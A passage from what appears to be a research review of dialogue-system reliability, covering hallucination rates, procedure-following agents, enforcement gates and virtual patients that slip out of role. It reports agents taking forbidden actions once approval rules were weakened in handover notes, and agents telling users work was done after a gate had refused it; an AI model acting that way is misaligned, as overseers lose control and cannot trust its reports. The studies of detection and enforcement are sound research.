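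On average, 71.8% of GPT-5's output failed, compared with 58.8% for its successor, GPT-5.2. With reasoning switched on, the rates fell to 64.8% and 53.8%. Larger models failed less often than smaller ones from the same developer. Raising the reasoning effort further did not always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 28.8% of claims at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

The rates are high partly because Fan and colleagues chose obscure topics and demanded detailed, sourced answers. They note that the GPT-5 family can have rates as low as around 1% on LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics. The rate of invention therefore depends at least as much on the question as on the model, and no single figure describes a "current" rate. Stronger models have also appeared since. The judge adds some uncertainty. In a check of only about 120 claims, it agreed with people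 on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

In the three subjects with citations, errors became more common in later turns. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own mistakes, and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming, errors became less common because the follow-up questions were usually narrower. A doctor's questions also tend to narrow, from how a patient is feeling to when the pain began, but an invented symptom at the start could shape every later answer.

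Recent work on self-contradiction uses puzzles more than ordinary conversation. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, found that even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were not fully consistent when comparing points on a line or working out relations in a family tree. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses the game of twenty questions, in which the model secretly picks an object and answers yes or no. Two of its answers may contradict each other. Its choice may also drift without any visible contradiction, for instance from a dog to a cat after it has confirmed only that the object is an animal with four legs. The experiment detects such drift by measuring the probability the model assigns to each candidate at every turn.

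Puzzles like these do not show whether contradictions in conversation have become rarer than BlenderBot's 8%. Similar hidden drift can occur in a simulated patient. If Ellen's file doesn't mention siblings, the model may have no settled answer until a student asks, so Ellen could have a sister in one student's conversation and none in another's.

### Retrieval and its remaining errors

The main remedy that needs no schema is retrieval, in which the program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Roller and colleagues tried an early version with BlenderBot. With access to Wikipedia, it correctly identified Zaremba as an AI researcher, but people found it slightly less engaging with retrieval than without. Roller and colleagues think this is because the short conversations rarely required knowledge and the model sometimes used it unnecessarily.

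Fan and colleagues measured how web search affected two of the strongest models in their test. The table gives the share of claims that failed or, for programming, the share of replies that failed.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
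| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus on programming, but these increases could be due to chance.

Most of the errors that remain with search are claims whose content the cited source does not support. On research questions, search reduced the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still had unsupported content, as did 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. One model cited a real paper about a set of test questions and said that they covered time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to research papers that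 are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results.

A model playing a simulated patient doesn't need a search engine, because the patient's file is short enough to include in its input every time. The remaining risk is that the model departs from the file. Fan and colleagues left this kind of error out of HalluHard because it depends heavily on whether a model obeys an instruction to use only the supplied text. The experiment by Dziri and colleagues is closer, since their models received the right passage and still added unsupported content in 36% to 82% of replies. However, those models are several generations old and were trained on conversations in which people also added unsupported content.

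Retrieval also cannot supply what the file leaves out. Kalai and colleagues recommend admitting uncertainty, which suits a question about a drug trial but not one about whether Ellen has a sister, because a real patient would know. A designer could write a fuller file, or let the model invent minor details and add each one to the file so that later replies agree with it. The second option keeps one conversation consistent, but different students would still meet different versions of Ellen unless they all started from the same expanded file.

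## Experiments on booking and service dialogues

Kane and colleagues compared single replies, but researchers who build booking assistants have compared whole systems over full conversations, because a program can check whether the customer got the right train or restaurant. In 2020 the best of these systems was a pipeline with hand-written rules, but within about a year a larger text model had matched improved pipelines. More recent experiments compare language-model agents that just read the procedure they have to follow with agents that use code to enforce it. These experiments measure completed tasks and broken procedures, but not role confusion.

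### Sixteen booking systems in 2020

Takanobu and colleagues assembled 16 systems from parts available in early 2020 and gave each the same 1,000 customer goals. The goals came from MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,400 written conversations about restaurants, trains, attractions and similar services. Four of the systems were pipelines, ten merged some neighbouring parts into one network, and two were end-to-end models.

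A program simulating a customer talked with each system. A conversation succeeded only if the system supplied everything the customer asked for, offered a place or train that met all the customer's conditions, and did so within 20 turns. The table shows seven of the systems.

| Understanding and tracking | Choice of action | Wording | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, then rules | Rules | Retrieved sentences | 80.9% |
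| MILU, then rules | Rules | Retrieved sentences | 77.6% |
| BERT, then rules | Learned (GDPL) | Retrieved sentences | 54.1% |
| BERT, then rules | Rules | Trained generator (SCLSTM) | 43.0% |
| One network for both (SUMBT) | Rules | Retrieved sentences | 27.8% |
| End-to-end model (DAMD) | | | 48.5% |
| End-to-end model (TSCP) | | | 11.8% |

The winning system depended on a neural network to understand the customer, although it is often called rule-based. Takanobu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a network pretrained on a large body of text, to recognize requests and details such as a price range. Rules then updated the record and chose the next step, and the program picked a sentence from the corpus to express it.

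Replacing only those retrieved sentences with a trained generator cut success from 80.9% to 43.0%. The generator's sentences matched human replies more closely on the usual measure of word overlap (51.6, versus 33.1 for retrieval). But when the generator was tested alone, its missing and extra values came to about 3% of the values it was supposed to state, and Takanobu and colleagues suspect that such errors matter more than style. The simulated customer may also account for some of the drop. Its neural network for interpreting replies was trained on the same corpus that supplied the retrieved sentences, so those may have been easier for it to interpret.

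The two end-to-end models also differed greatly from each other. DAMD, which performed better, writes out a code for what each party is doing before it replies, and Takanobu and colleagues say this makes it behave like a pipeline. TSCP records only values copied from the conversation, not the service or field they belong to. It offered a suitable place for only 14% of the goals that required one.

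The gap widened with harder goals. When the customer needed three services in one conversation, the best pipeline succeeded 69% of the time, DAMD 12% and TSCP 1%. Much of this weakness did not show up in single-turn tests. TSCP scored 45.3% on a single-turn version of the success measure because every turn started from a correct history, so its earlier mistakes could not affect later turns. Kane and colleagues' comparison of SOPHIE with the fine-tuned network also started every turn from a correct history.

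Takanobu and colleagues then hired 100 crowdworkers to talk with five of the systems. The best pipeline succeeded in 62% of these conversations, and the other four systems in 14% to 27%, with DAMD at 23%. The top of the ranking was the same as with the simulator, but most systems did much worse with people.

### How the gap closed

In *Joint System-Wise Optimization for Pipeline Goal-Oriented Dialog System*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2021) examined which part was limiting the best pipeline's performance. They kept the tracking rules and wording templates, and retrained the other two parts.

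Lin and colleagues used the simulated customer to train the system's language understanding. The simulator first selects a meaning, for example that the customer needs a museum in the centre, and then turns it into a sentence. Every sentence therefore comes with its correct interpretation, and the simulator can produce as many labelled examples as the training needs. They added these examples to the human data and left the hand-written rules for choosing actions unchanged. Success in simulation rose from 81.6% to 91.4%. The rules had been adequate, and the system had been failing because it misread the customer. SOPHIE's developers reached the same diagnosis about gist clauses.

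The full system, which also learned which actions to choose, reached 93.8%. The strongest end-to-end competitor, SOLOIST+, scored 83.5% with the simulator. Like DialoGPT, it was built on GPT-2. Twenty people then held 100 conversations with each system.

| System | Simulated customer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule-based pipeline | 81.6% | 62% |
| Same rules, better understanding | 91.4% | 78% |
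| Better understanding and learned actions | 93.8% | 78% |
| SOLOIST+ (end-to-end) | 83.5% | 77% |

The pipelines led SOLOIST+ by about 8 to 10 percentage points with the simulator, but by only one point with people. Lin and colleagues had trained their system with the same simulator that tested it, which probably inflated its simulated score. They took the 62% for the original pipeline from Takanobu and colleagues, and report that the pipeline did even worse in their own test.

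SOLOIST+, which is built on a general text model of modest size, matched a carefully tuned four-part pipeline, so one network can do the work of all four parts. It still had some structure, because models of this type write out a record of what the customer wants as well as the reply, and its developers added careful processing of the output. The comparison doesn't show how well the model would do without the written record.

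### Flow charts as input to a model

A pipeline's rules apply to one set of tasks, and a network trained on transcripts learns the procedures in those transcripts, so neither can handle a new task without more work. Mosig, Mehri and Kober (2020) collected the STAR dataset to test whether a network could follow a new procedure when given a description of it.

STAR contains 5,820 conversations about 24 tasks, from booking a doctor's appointment to maintaining a spaceship. Pairs of crowdworkers played customer and assistant. The worker playing the assistant saw a flow chart of the task and a list of suggested replies. The customer received instructions that made the conversation less predictable, such as a message that a water pipe had burst at the hotel and the booking was cancelled.

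Mosig and colleagues call these flow charts schemas. In the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, which has 16,142 conversations, a schema is instead a list of data fields and possible requests, and it doesn't determine what the assistant should do next.

Mosig and colleagues found that in single-task conversations, human assistants with the chart in front of them asked the opening questions in the right order 91% of the time on average. This is a useful reference point for the failures of language models, although it covers only the beginning of each conversation.

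#### The Schema Attention Model

In *Schema-Guided Paradigm for Zero-Shot Dialog*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2021) built the Schema Attention Model, the network that Kane describes, to predict the assistant's next action from these charts. Suppose a customer wants to check a bank balance. When the assistant asks for the account number, the customer says they have forgotten both the number and the PIN.

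1. The model takes every point in the chart where the customer speaks or a database returns a result. It joins the text of that point to the assistant's line before it, for example "Could you tell me your account number?" followed by "I don't know my account number."
2. It compares each word of the conversation with each word of these texts. The better a text fits, the larger its share of the total attention. Call the share of point i pᵢ.
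3. Each point has an arrow to one action, so the model passes the point's share on to that action:

$$P(a) = \sum_{i:\ \text{next}(i) = a} p_i$$

In this example, the model attends mostly to the point in the schema where the customer has forgotten the number. An arrow leads from there to a security question, so the model asks for the customer's date of birth. An earlier schema-guided model told the same customer that it could not authenticate them.

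Mehri and Eskenazi trained the model on 22 tasks and tested it on a 23rd, repeating this for every task. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a chart | 73.8 | 31.2 |
| Schema Attention Model | 70.4 | 53.3 |
| Same model with the older charts | 54.4 | 33.8 |

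The chart added 22 points on unseen tasks and nothing on familiar ones. The network without a chart is a weak baseline on unseen tasks, because it cannot choose an action that never appeared in its training data. The Schema Attention Model still chose the wrong next action in about 44% of cases, even though Mehri and Eskenazi used only conversations with cooperative customers.

The last row shows that the gain depends largely on how the chart is drawn. With the older charts, which described mainly what the assistant does, the same model lost most of its gain. The new charts also include what a customer might say at each point, and each took 15 to 45 minutes to write.

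### When the procedure goes wrong but the facts are right

An assistant can follow the wrong procedure without saying anything false, which *DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) calls procedural hallucination. The paper describes an agent's intended behaviour by four components: the stages of the conversation, the actions available to the agent, the rule for moving from one stage to the next, and the goal. It distinguishes four ways this behaviour can go wrong. In the examples below, a customer has given his name, Mark, and asked to book an apartment viewing. The agent should now ask which apartment he wants to see.

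| Type | What changes | The agent's next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong workflow | The agent follows a valid procedure for another task | Starts an apartment search and asks about his budget |
| Wrong step | The rule for choosing the next step | Announces that the viewing is booked |
| Wrong goal | The purpose of the conversation | Suggests co-living instead |
| Conflicting instruction | A second goal sometimes overrides the first | Asks him to confirm that his name is Mark |

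The second example is also a false statement, since no booking exists. The other three would pass a test for invented content, so such a test can miss role confusion.

#### How the dialogues were forked

Burdisso and colleagues needed conversations in which they knew exactly where the agent departed from the procedure. They had two copies of the language model Gemma 4 31B play the customer and the agent, using role instructions and flow charts from STAR. This produced 2,134 conversations in which the agent was told to follow the procedure faithfully.

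They then ran each conversation again with the same random seed, so that it unfolded as before, apart from occasional small changes in wording. Just before a chosen turn, they added an instruction to misbehave in one of the four ways. For a conversation with T agent turns, the four possible positions were

$$t_k = 1 + \text{round}\!\left(\frac{(k-1)\,T}{4}\right), \quad k = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

In a conversation with eight agent turns, for example, the forks start at turns 1, 3, 5 and 7. Four types at four positions give 16 forks per conversation, and 36,278 conversations in total.

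Thirty volunteers checked the result on 428 conversations. They first rated how well each conversation followed its procedure, without knowing how Burdisso and colleagues had made it. For the first three types, the average rating was 14 out of 100 when the fork came at the start and 58 when it came at the last position. Unforked conversations scored 94. When the volunteers saw the added instruction, they confirmed in 91% of the forks that the agent had carried it out. As a control, they saw such instructions with unforked conversations and wrongly confirmed them 8% of the time. They placed the start of the misbehaviour within one turn of the true position in 77% of cases.

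#### Finding the turn

In the hardest of DIALFORK's three tests, a detector must find the turn where the agent starts to go wrong. Simple statistical detectors did surprisingly well. They sort each turn into a category by its meaning, learn from unforked conversations which categories usually follow each other, and flag unlikely transitions.

| Detector | Forks flagged | Average error in turns | False alarms |
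|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical, reading one turn at a time | 93% to 95% | 1.9 to 2.2 | 12% to 16% |
| Five language models, whole conversation | 72% to 83% | 4.5 to 6.5 | 10% to 30% |
| Same models, with the workflow as well | 93% to 97% | 1.8 to 2.6 | 17% to 82% |

Conflicting instructions were the hardest to locate. The statistical detectors missed the start by about four turns on average, compared with one or two for the other types, perhaps because an agent that sometimes asks an unnecessary question still makes progress.

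The false alarm rates are too high for most uses. If 2% of an agent's conversations went off track, and a detector caught 93% of them but raised false alarms on 12% of the rest, only about one alarm in seven would be correct. The statistical detectors' training and test conversations also came from the same model, and real conversations vary more.

DIALFORK tests detectors. Burdisso and colleagues instructed its agents to misbehave, so it does not estimate how often language models depart from a procedure on their own.

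### The whole procedure in a prompt, or one step at a time

Experiments that give agents real tasks provide evidence of how often they break procedures. Developers can have a program move the conversation through the procedure, or give the model the procedure as text. According to *FlowAgent* (2025), using a program achieves high compliance, but the model often loses its flexibility. *PolicyGuide* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which even strong models had trouble following workflows given to them as text.

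*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes CALM, a commercial framework by the software company Rasa. A language model translates what the customer says into commands in a small formal language, and ordinary code uses these commands to carry out the business procedure. Rasa advertises that an assistant built this way follows predefined logic without inventing the next step. This is a plausible consequence of the design, but Bocklisch and colleagues compared CALM only with older systems that sort each message into a fixed set of intents. They found that CALM took less effort to develop and handled complex conversations that those systems could not. They did not test it against a language model with the procedure in its prompt.

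Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, compared two versions of an agent on their test, JourneyBench, which has 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loan applications and telecommunications. One version received the entire procedure in a single prompt, with its branches written as if-then statements. In the other, code gave the model one step at a time, with only the tools for that step. After each tool call, the code checked the result and selected the next step. If a risk assessment came back as "high", for example, the code did not give the model the instructions for approving the loan.

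A conversation scores zero if the agent leaves out a tool call, adds one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, the score is the share of values, such as the applicant's number, that the agent passed on correctly. The table shows the average scores for GPT-4o.

| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | Code selects the step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
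| The customer lacks a required detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |
| Average over the three subjects | 0.564 | 0.717 |

The agent with the long prompt and the agent with code selecting its steps performed equally well when nothing went wrong. The long-prompt agent failed mainly because it continued after a failed tool call or without the details it needed, whereas the other agent stopped. With code selecting the steps, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.649, higher than GPT-4o with the long prompt.

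Selecting the step in code did not prevent invented values. In one example, the customer gave a credit score of 720, and the agent submitted 700, a sample value from the tool's description. Balaji and colleagues saw this error in both versions and report that it was less common when the model was given only the current step's tools, but they give no count.

All four models tested date from 2024. Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which sells a system of the second kind. Apart from the difference in enforcement, the step-by-step version also gives the model a much shorter prompt at each step, which alone might account for some of the gain.

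### From showing the rules to enforcing them

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, separated these effects by keeping the model, the task and the user's messages the same and changing only how the agent learned which steps were done, blocked or cancelled. In their main test, the agent works through a purchasing plan with steps such as obtaining an insurance certificate and selecting a supplier. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished work in ways that could sound like new requests.

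The four versions were:

- *Transcript:* the agent has the plan and the conversation so far.
- *Checklist:* a program adds an accurate list of every step's status to each message.
- *Directive:* a program works out which step the user means and tells the agent what follows, for example that the step is already done.
- *Enforcement:* the agent receives the same directive, and code also refuses any action that the plan doesn't allow at that point.

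In one conversation, the agent had already obtained the insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again. When given only the transcript, the agent ordered the certificate a second time. When given the checklist, it noted that the step was "already marked DONE" but still ordered the certificate again. When given a directive, it confirmed that the work was finished and took no further action.

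A conversation counted as a success only if the agent made no mistake in any of the 44 turns. By this standard, an agent that gets 98% of turns right would pass only 41% of conversations if its errors were independent. The table shows success on ten-step plans, with 128 conversations per cell.

| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
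| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directive | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

When the model ran without reasoning, telling it what to do helped far more than showing it an accurate record. Enforcement made the weaker model as reliable as the stronger one. The advantage of enforcement over directives is less certain for Qwen3-235B, because the main scoring counts an agent as repeating a finished step if it quotes the step's code, even when it declines to repeat the step. Under a more lenient scoring, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

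Better models need less of this help. When the plan said that each step should be done only once, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in all 32 of its conversations with only the transcript, so a gate could not have improved the result. Without that instruction, it succeeded in 16.

The agent did better when it had to keep its own status list than when it had the accurate checklist. Qwen3-235B without reasoning succeeded in 70% of conversations with its own list and 55% with the checklist, even though no program verified what it wrote. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down a state influences a model's behaviour more than reading it does. Their suggestion fits the remedy for echoing in which each agent had to write its role in a field every turn.

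Zhang and colleagues also tested their gate on the airline part of τ²-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. The gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It blocked every booking change that would have broken the airline's policy, but 35% of conversations still contained a wrong change, down from 54%. A change can comply with the policy and still not be the one the customer needed. The gate made no difference for the smaller model, which rarely attempted changes that violated the policy.

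#### Rules that weaken when agents rewrite them

Rules kept as text can also be weakened when several agents share the work and each writes a summary for the next. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this in simulated office tasks. In one task, a reviewing agent correctly noted that nobody had approved sending a document outside the company. In the handover note, the approval was described as a formality, and the next agent acknowledged that it was missing but still asked to send the document.

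The experiment covered 1,296 such cases, and the reviewer had identified the obstacle in all of them. When the program passed on the reviewer's finding unchanged, every restriction stayed in force and no agent chose a forbidden action. After several rounds of summarizing, 97.2% of the restrictions had lost their force, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Notes that left the problem for someone else to settle weakened fewer restrictions (76.7%) but led to forbidden actions more often, in 60.8% of cases.

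Sun and colleagues found that the damage was reversible. In a separate test with badly weakened notes, agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers added four fields to the same notes, stating that the work must stop, what is missing, who can provide it, and what to do in the meantime. Telling the last agent to check for authorization instead lowered the rate to 1.6%, but the notes remained as misleading as before.

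A developer of a simulated patient could create the same problem by having a model summarize a long conversation or patient file. The model could easily shorten a rule such as "mention the drinking only if the doctor asks directly" to "the patient drinks", and the simulated patient would then volunteer it. The program can avoid this by copying such rules word for word into every prompt.

### Errors that enforcement leaves

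Code can enforce a rule only by relying on a record of what the customer said and what has happened. In most of these designs, a language model supplies both parts of that record, and either may be inaccurate.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by having another model reword all the user's requests. The component that matches requests to steps had been almost perfect on the original wording, but it misclassified about 2.4% of the reworded requests, or roughly one per conversation. Success fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives. The versions with only a transcript or a checklist did not get significantly worse, since they have no such component. Enforcement still had the highest score, but one misclassified request was enough to make the program mark an unfinished step as done, and the agent then skipped that step.

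Some requests did not fit the flow. When a user asked for two steps at once, the matching component selected neither, and the gate allowed whichever permitted step the agent chose. The gate also blocked legitimate steps, and the agent could not override it. Qwen3-235B missed 68 steps under enforcement, 35 of them because the program had misread the original plan and wrongly treated them as blocked.

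*An Auditable Symbolic–RAG–Generative AI Architecture for Goal-Oriented Conversation Orchestration* (González and Díaz, 2026) describes a similar case from sales conversations, a system called GRACE. It keeps four yes-or-no flags for the information it needs from a visitor to an estate agent's website: budget, location, requirements and contact details. A language model determines which flags a message satisfies. Code then prevents flags from changing back from yes to no and ensures that the system asks only about flags still set to no.

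In 119 scripted turns from an estate agent and a cleaning company, no flag was reversed, as the design requires. All four flags were correct after 84.9% of turns. GRACE marked something as known 131 times, 11 of them for the wrong item or at the wrong moment. When one visitor said "I need three bedrooms and a swimming pool", GRACE marked the budget as known. Because flags can never be reset, such an error lasts, and the system may never ask about the budget. Later turns often filled in what GRACE had missed, and 32 of the 34 conversations ended with the correct flags. González and Díaz work for the company that makes GRACE. They did not compare it with any other system, so the figures don't show whether the flags work better than a plain prompt.

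Enforcement can also lead to false statements, because a gate controls the agent's actions but not its messages to the user. In Zhang and colleagues' test with the smaller model, the gate refused 86 actions, and the agent learned of each refusal only on the next turn. In 70 of these cases, its message read as if the work had been done. When the program reported the refusal before the agent replied, none of the agent's 89 messages after a refusal claimed success. The hybrid SOPHIE has the same division of labour between schema and language model.

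In one test, PM-Bench, enforcement lowered scores. PM-Bench requires an agent to notice from ordinary text that it is time to do something it was asked to do earlier. A record of completed steps cannot show whether that time has come, so the gate has to rely on a model's judgement. Qwen3-235B scored 0.77 when it only saw the record and 0.70 to 0.72 with the gates. For the smaller model, a gate that enforced this judgement refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct, and the score fell to 0.55, below the 0.63 for a plain transcript.

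A simulated patient needs both kinds of decision. A program can record that the doctor has explained the scan and, once it has recognized the explanation, reliably keep the patient from asking about it again. Deciding whether the doctor has shown empathy requires a judgement about free text. SOPHIE's rule that she asks for a break after three responses without empathy therefore resembles PM-Bench more than a booking, and a strict rule will repeat any mistakes the program makes in recognizing empathy.

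## Virtual patients used by learners

Medical students have heard virtual patients start to talk like doctors, even when the model's instructions forbade it. Role confusion is therefore a problem in practice as well as in the laboratory, but studies with learners rarely count how often it happens. Most measure what students learned, how they rated the system, or how well the replies matched the patient's file. A few also compare a structured design with a plain language model.

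### Rule-based patients

Before language models, virtual patients mostly matched the learner's question to an answer that developers had written. Kane and colleagues cite 60% to 80% accuracy for such systems, so a patient would mishandle four to eight questions in a 20-question interview. *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the early systems as structured but inflexible, with limited realism.

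Language models have since made it much easier to recognise what a question is about. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort 4,631 medical questions into 31 types, and it chose the right type for 96.3%. GPT-4o had written the questions and medical students had removed the ambiguous ones, so real learners' questions would be harder to classify.

### The hybrid SOPHIE

The version of SOPHIE that learners used in 2024 combines a schema with a language model. In *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care*, its developers Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2025) considered rules alone too rigid and language models alone too unpredictable.

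1. A skill classifier checks whether the learner has shown empathy, been explicit, or empowered the patient to take part in decisions. It consists of hand-written rules and a small neural network, and either of them can tag the statement with a skill.
2. The schema uses these tags to work out where the conversation stands, and suggests a reply.
3. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo uses the suggestion to write what SOPHIE says.
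4. If the learner raises something outside the schema, gpt-3.5-turbo answers alone.

Because the model writes every sentence, the schema cannot guarantee that SOPHIE talks like a patient. Outside the schema, SOPHIE is an ordinary prompted chat model.

#### The randomized trial

*Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 51 students and practising clinicians. Each participant broke bad news to a human standardized patient over video, trained for up to 30 minutes, and then talked to the same actor in a different case. One group practised with SOPHIE in three short conversations, each followed by automated feedback. The control group read a paper about the same skills. The actor and four other raters scored every conversation. The table gives the average scores from the 2025 report, on a scale from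 0 to 1.

| Skill | SOPHIE group, before and after | Gain | Control group, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 0.41 → 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.49 → 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Be explicit | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Empathize | 0.51 → 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Overall | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.59 → 0.65 | 0.06 |

The SOPHIE group improved more on every skill, but it also started lower, and the two groups finished at nearly the same level. People who score low the first time have more room to improve, and some would do better the second time by chance alone. SOPHIE's overall advantage is 0.09 measured by gains and 0.02 measured by final scores, so the true effect is probably somewhere in between. Haut and colleagues also compared participants with overlapping starting scores on empowerment, the only skill where the starting gap was statistically significant.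 The SOPHIE group still gained more, 0.16 compared with 0.08.

The two reports differ in the p-value for empathy, which is 0.002 in the 2025 report and 0.04 in the journal version. The reported effect size (Cohen's d of 0.59) fits 0.04, so the evidence for empathy is weaker than the 2025 report suggested.

The trial does not test whether the schema keeps the patient in role. The control group had neither conversation practice nor feedback, so either could explain the difference between the groups, whatever program produced SOPHIE's replies. Participants rated the feedback 4.7 out of 5 and SOPHIE's realism 3.4. Testing the schema would require another group that received the same feedback but practised with gpt-3.5-turbo alone, and a count of the replies in which the patient spoke as the doctor. The trial measured only communication scores and participants' opinions.

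Participants noticed lines that didn't sound like a patient, such as "Thank you for allowing me to express my emotions", which they found robotic. A communication teacher might want to hear this, so it may be a side effect of steering the conversation towards a lesson. Haut and colleagues do not say whether the line came from the schema or from the language model.

### Instructions alone

Emerson, Evanini and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI for Virtual Standardized Patients using a Speech-to-Speech LLM*, tried a design with no schema. They used Amazon's Nova Sonic, a model that responds to speech directly with speech, and gave it a long prompt with each patient's symptoms and history. Twenty third-year medical students interviewed four such patients, producing 75 usable conversations.

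The prompt told the model, in capital letters, that it was only a patient and must never act as a doctor or assistant. It also listed phrases to avoid, such as "What seems to be the problem?" Even so, Emerson and colleagues call role confusion the most significant barrier they found.

In the published transcript, a student interviews a man who has been vomiting for three days. The model gives 14 replies in character. When the student then says only "okay", the model says it is sorry to hear what the student is going through and adds, "Let's see what we can do to help you feel better." It returns to the patient role at the next question. Near the end, the student sums up the symptoms and says "okay" again. This time the model proposes medication for the vomiting and constipation and says that "we" will monitor the blood sugar, which gives the student a treatment plan that the student might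 have worked out alone. The student calls this a good place to start, and the model thanks the doctor.

Emerson and colleagues did not count how often this happened. In the students' published comments, at least six of the 20 describe a patient who spoke as the doctor. Several noticed it after pausing to think, and one after thanking the patient. Both slips in the transcript followed a turn that contained only "okay". The model probably falls back on what assistants usually say because such a turn gives it no question to answer.

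These findings cast doubt on Shekkizhar and colleagues' expectation that a human partner would keep the model in role. Unlike chat models talking to each other, people hesitate and murmur while they think.

Emerson and colleagues recommend stronger prompting, but that seems unlikely to be enough given how explicit the prompt already was. A small rule in the program might work better, such as one that holds back the model's reply until the student has asked or told the patient something. They did not test such a rule.

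The students also complained that the patients revealed too much. One student noted that a patient listed, without being asked, the symptoms it did and did not have, which spoils an exercise in asking the right questions. Several of the structured designs described below therefore control what the patient reveals.

### What the error rates count

Li and Lebai Lutfi (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*, reviewed 39 studies and found low hallucination rates, between 0.31% and 5%. But if these are rates per reply and errors are independent, a virtual patient that gives 20 replies per interview would hallucinate at least once in 6% to 64% of interviews. The studies also differed in what they counted, so the range combines different measures.

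Human actors make mistakes too. In *Automated Evaluation of Standardized Patients with LLMs* (Emerson, Ha and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled the replies of trained standardized patients in 41 interviews. The experts marked 2% to 3% of replies as incorrect, a label that included made-up details, but they agreed only moderately with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.50). The rates for language models are in a similar range, although a fair comparison would need the same experts to label both.

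*Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 virtual patients created with GPT-4o from real conversations between doctors and patients. Experts agreed well when marking hallucinations, omissions and repetitions, but the abstract gives no error rates. Other participants tried to tell the virtual patients from the real ones and did worse than chance. A virtual patient can still seem convincing when it invents things, because a reader who has not seen the patient's file has no way to notice.

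*A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients* (2026) has the clearest count of misleading replies for two designs. Physicians marked such replies from a patient built from five cooperating agents and from a patient played by a single model.

| Source | What counts as an error | Rate | Is role confusion included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Lebai Lutfi | Factually incorrect or contextually irrelevant content | 0.31% to 5% | Only if a rater calls the reply irrelevant |
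| Emerson, Ha and colleagues | Inaccurate, off-topic or made-up replies | 2% to 3%, for human actors | Only if a rater calls the reply off-topic |
| Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues | Hallucinations, omissions and repetitions | Not in the abstract | No category for it |
| *Multiagent Framework* | Medically inaccurate replies based on information from outside the case report | 1.28% with five agents, 4.72% with one model | Only if the reply is also medically inaccurate |

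None of these definitions has a separate category for role confusion. If a virtual patient asks the learner what seems to be the problem, a strict rater might mark the reply as off-topic, but it would then be counted only as part of a general error rate.

Automatic error counting is not yet a reliable substitute for expert review. Emerson, Ha and colleagues asked GPT-4o to apply the experts' five labels to the actors' replies. Using the better of two methods, it agreed with the experts on 67% of replies. Labelling every reply "correct" would have agreed with them on 72%. GPT-4o did beat that baseline on a measure that gives credit for finding the rarer labels. A newer model used as a judge would still need to be checked against people.

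### Designs that add structure

#### Five agents instead of one model

In the multiagent framework, one agent builds a personality for the patient and another divides the case report into small facts and retrieves the relevant ones. A third classifies the student's question, a fourth writes the reply, and a fifth checks it. With the same underlying model, Qwen3-32B, the framework reduced misleading replies from 4.72% to 1.28% on dental cases. It did not make the clinical answers more accurate, as the physicians judged 96.2% of them correct with five agents and 97.4% with a single model, a difference that could be due to chance.

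The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the five-agent structure, because the single model worked from the teacher's brief description of the patient, while the five-agent version expanded that description into a detailed profile with habits and defence mechanisms. A single model with the same profile might have done as well. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and no students took part. The framework's patient also tended to overreact to leading questions, which real learners often ask.

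#### Releasing facts by type of question

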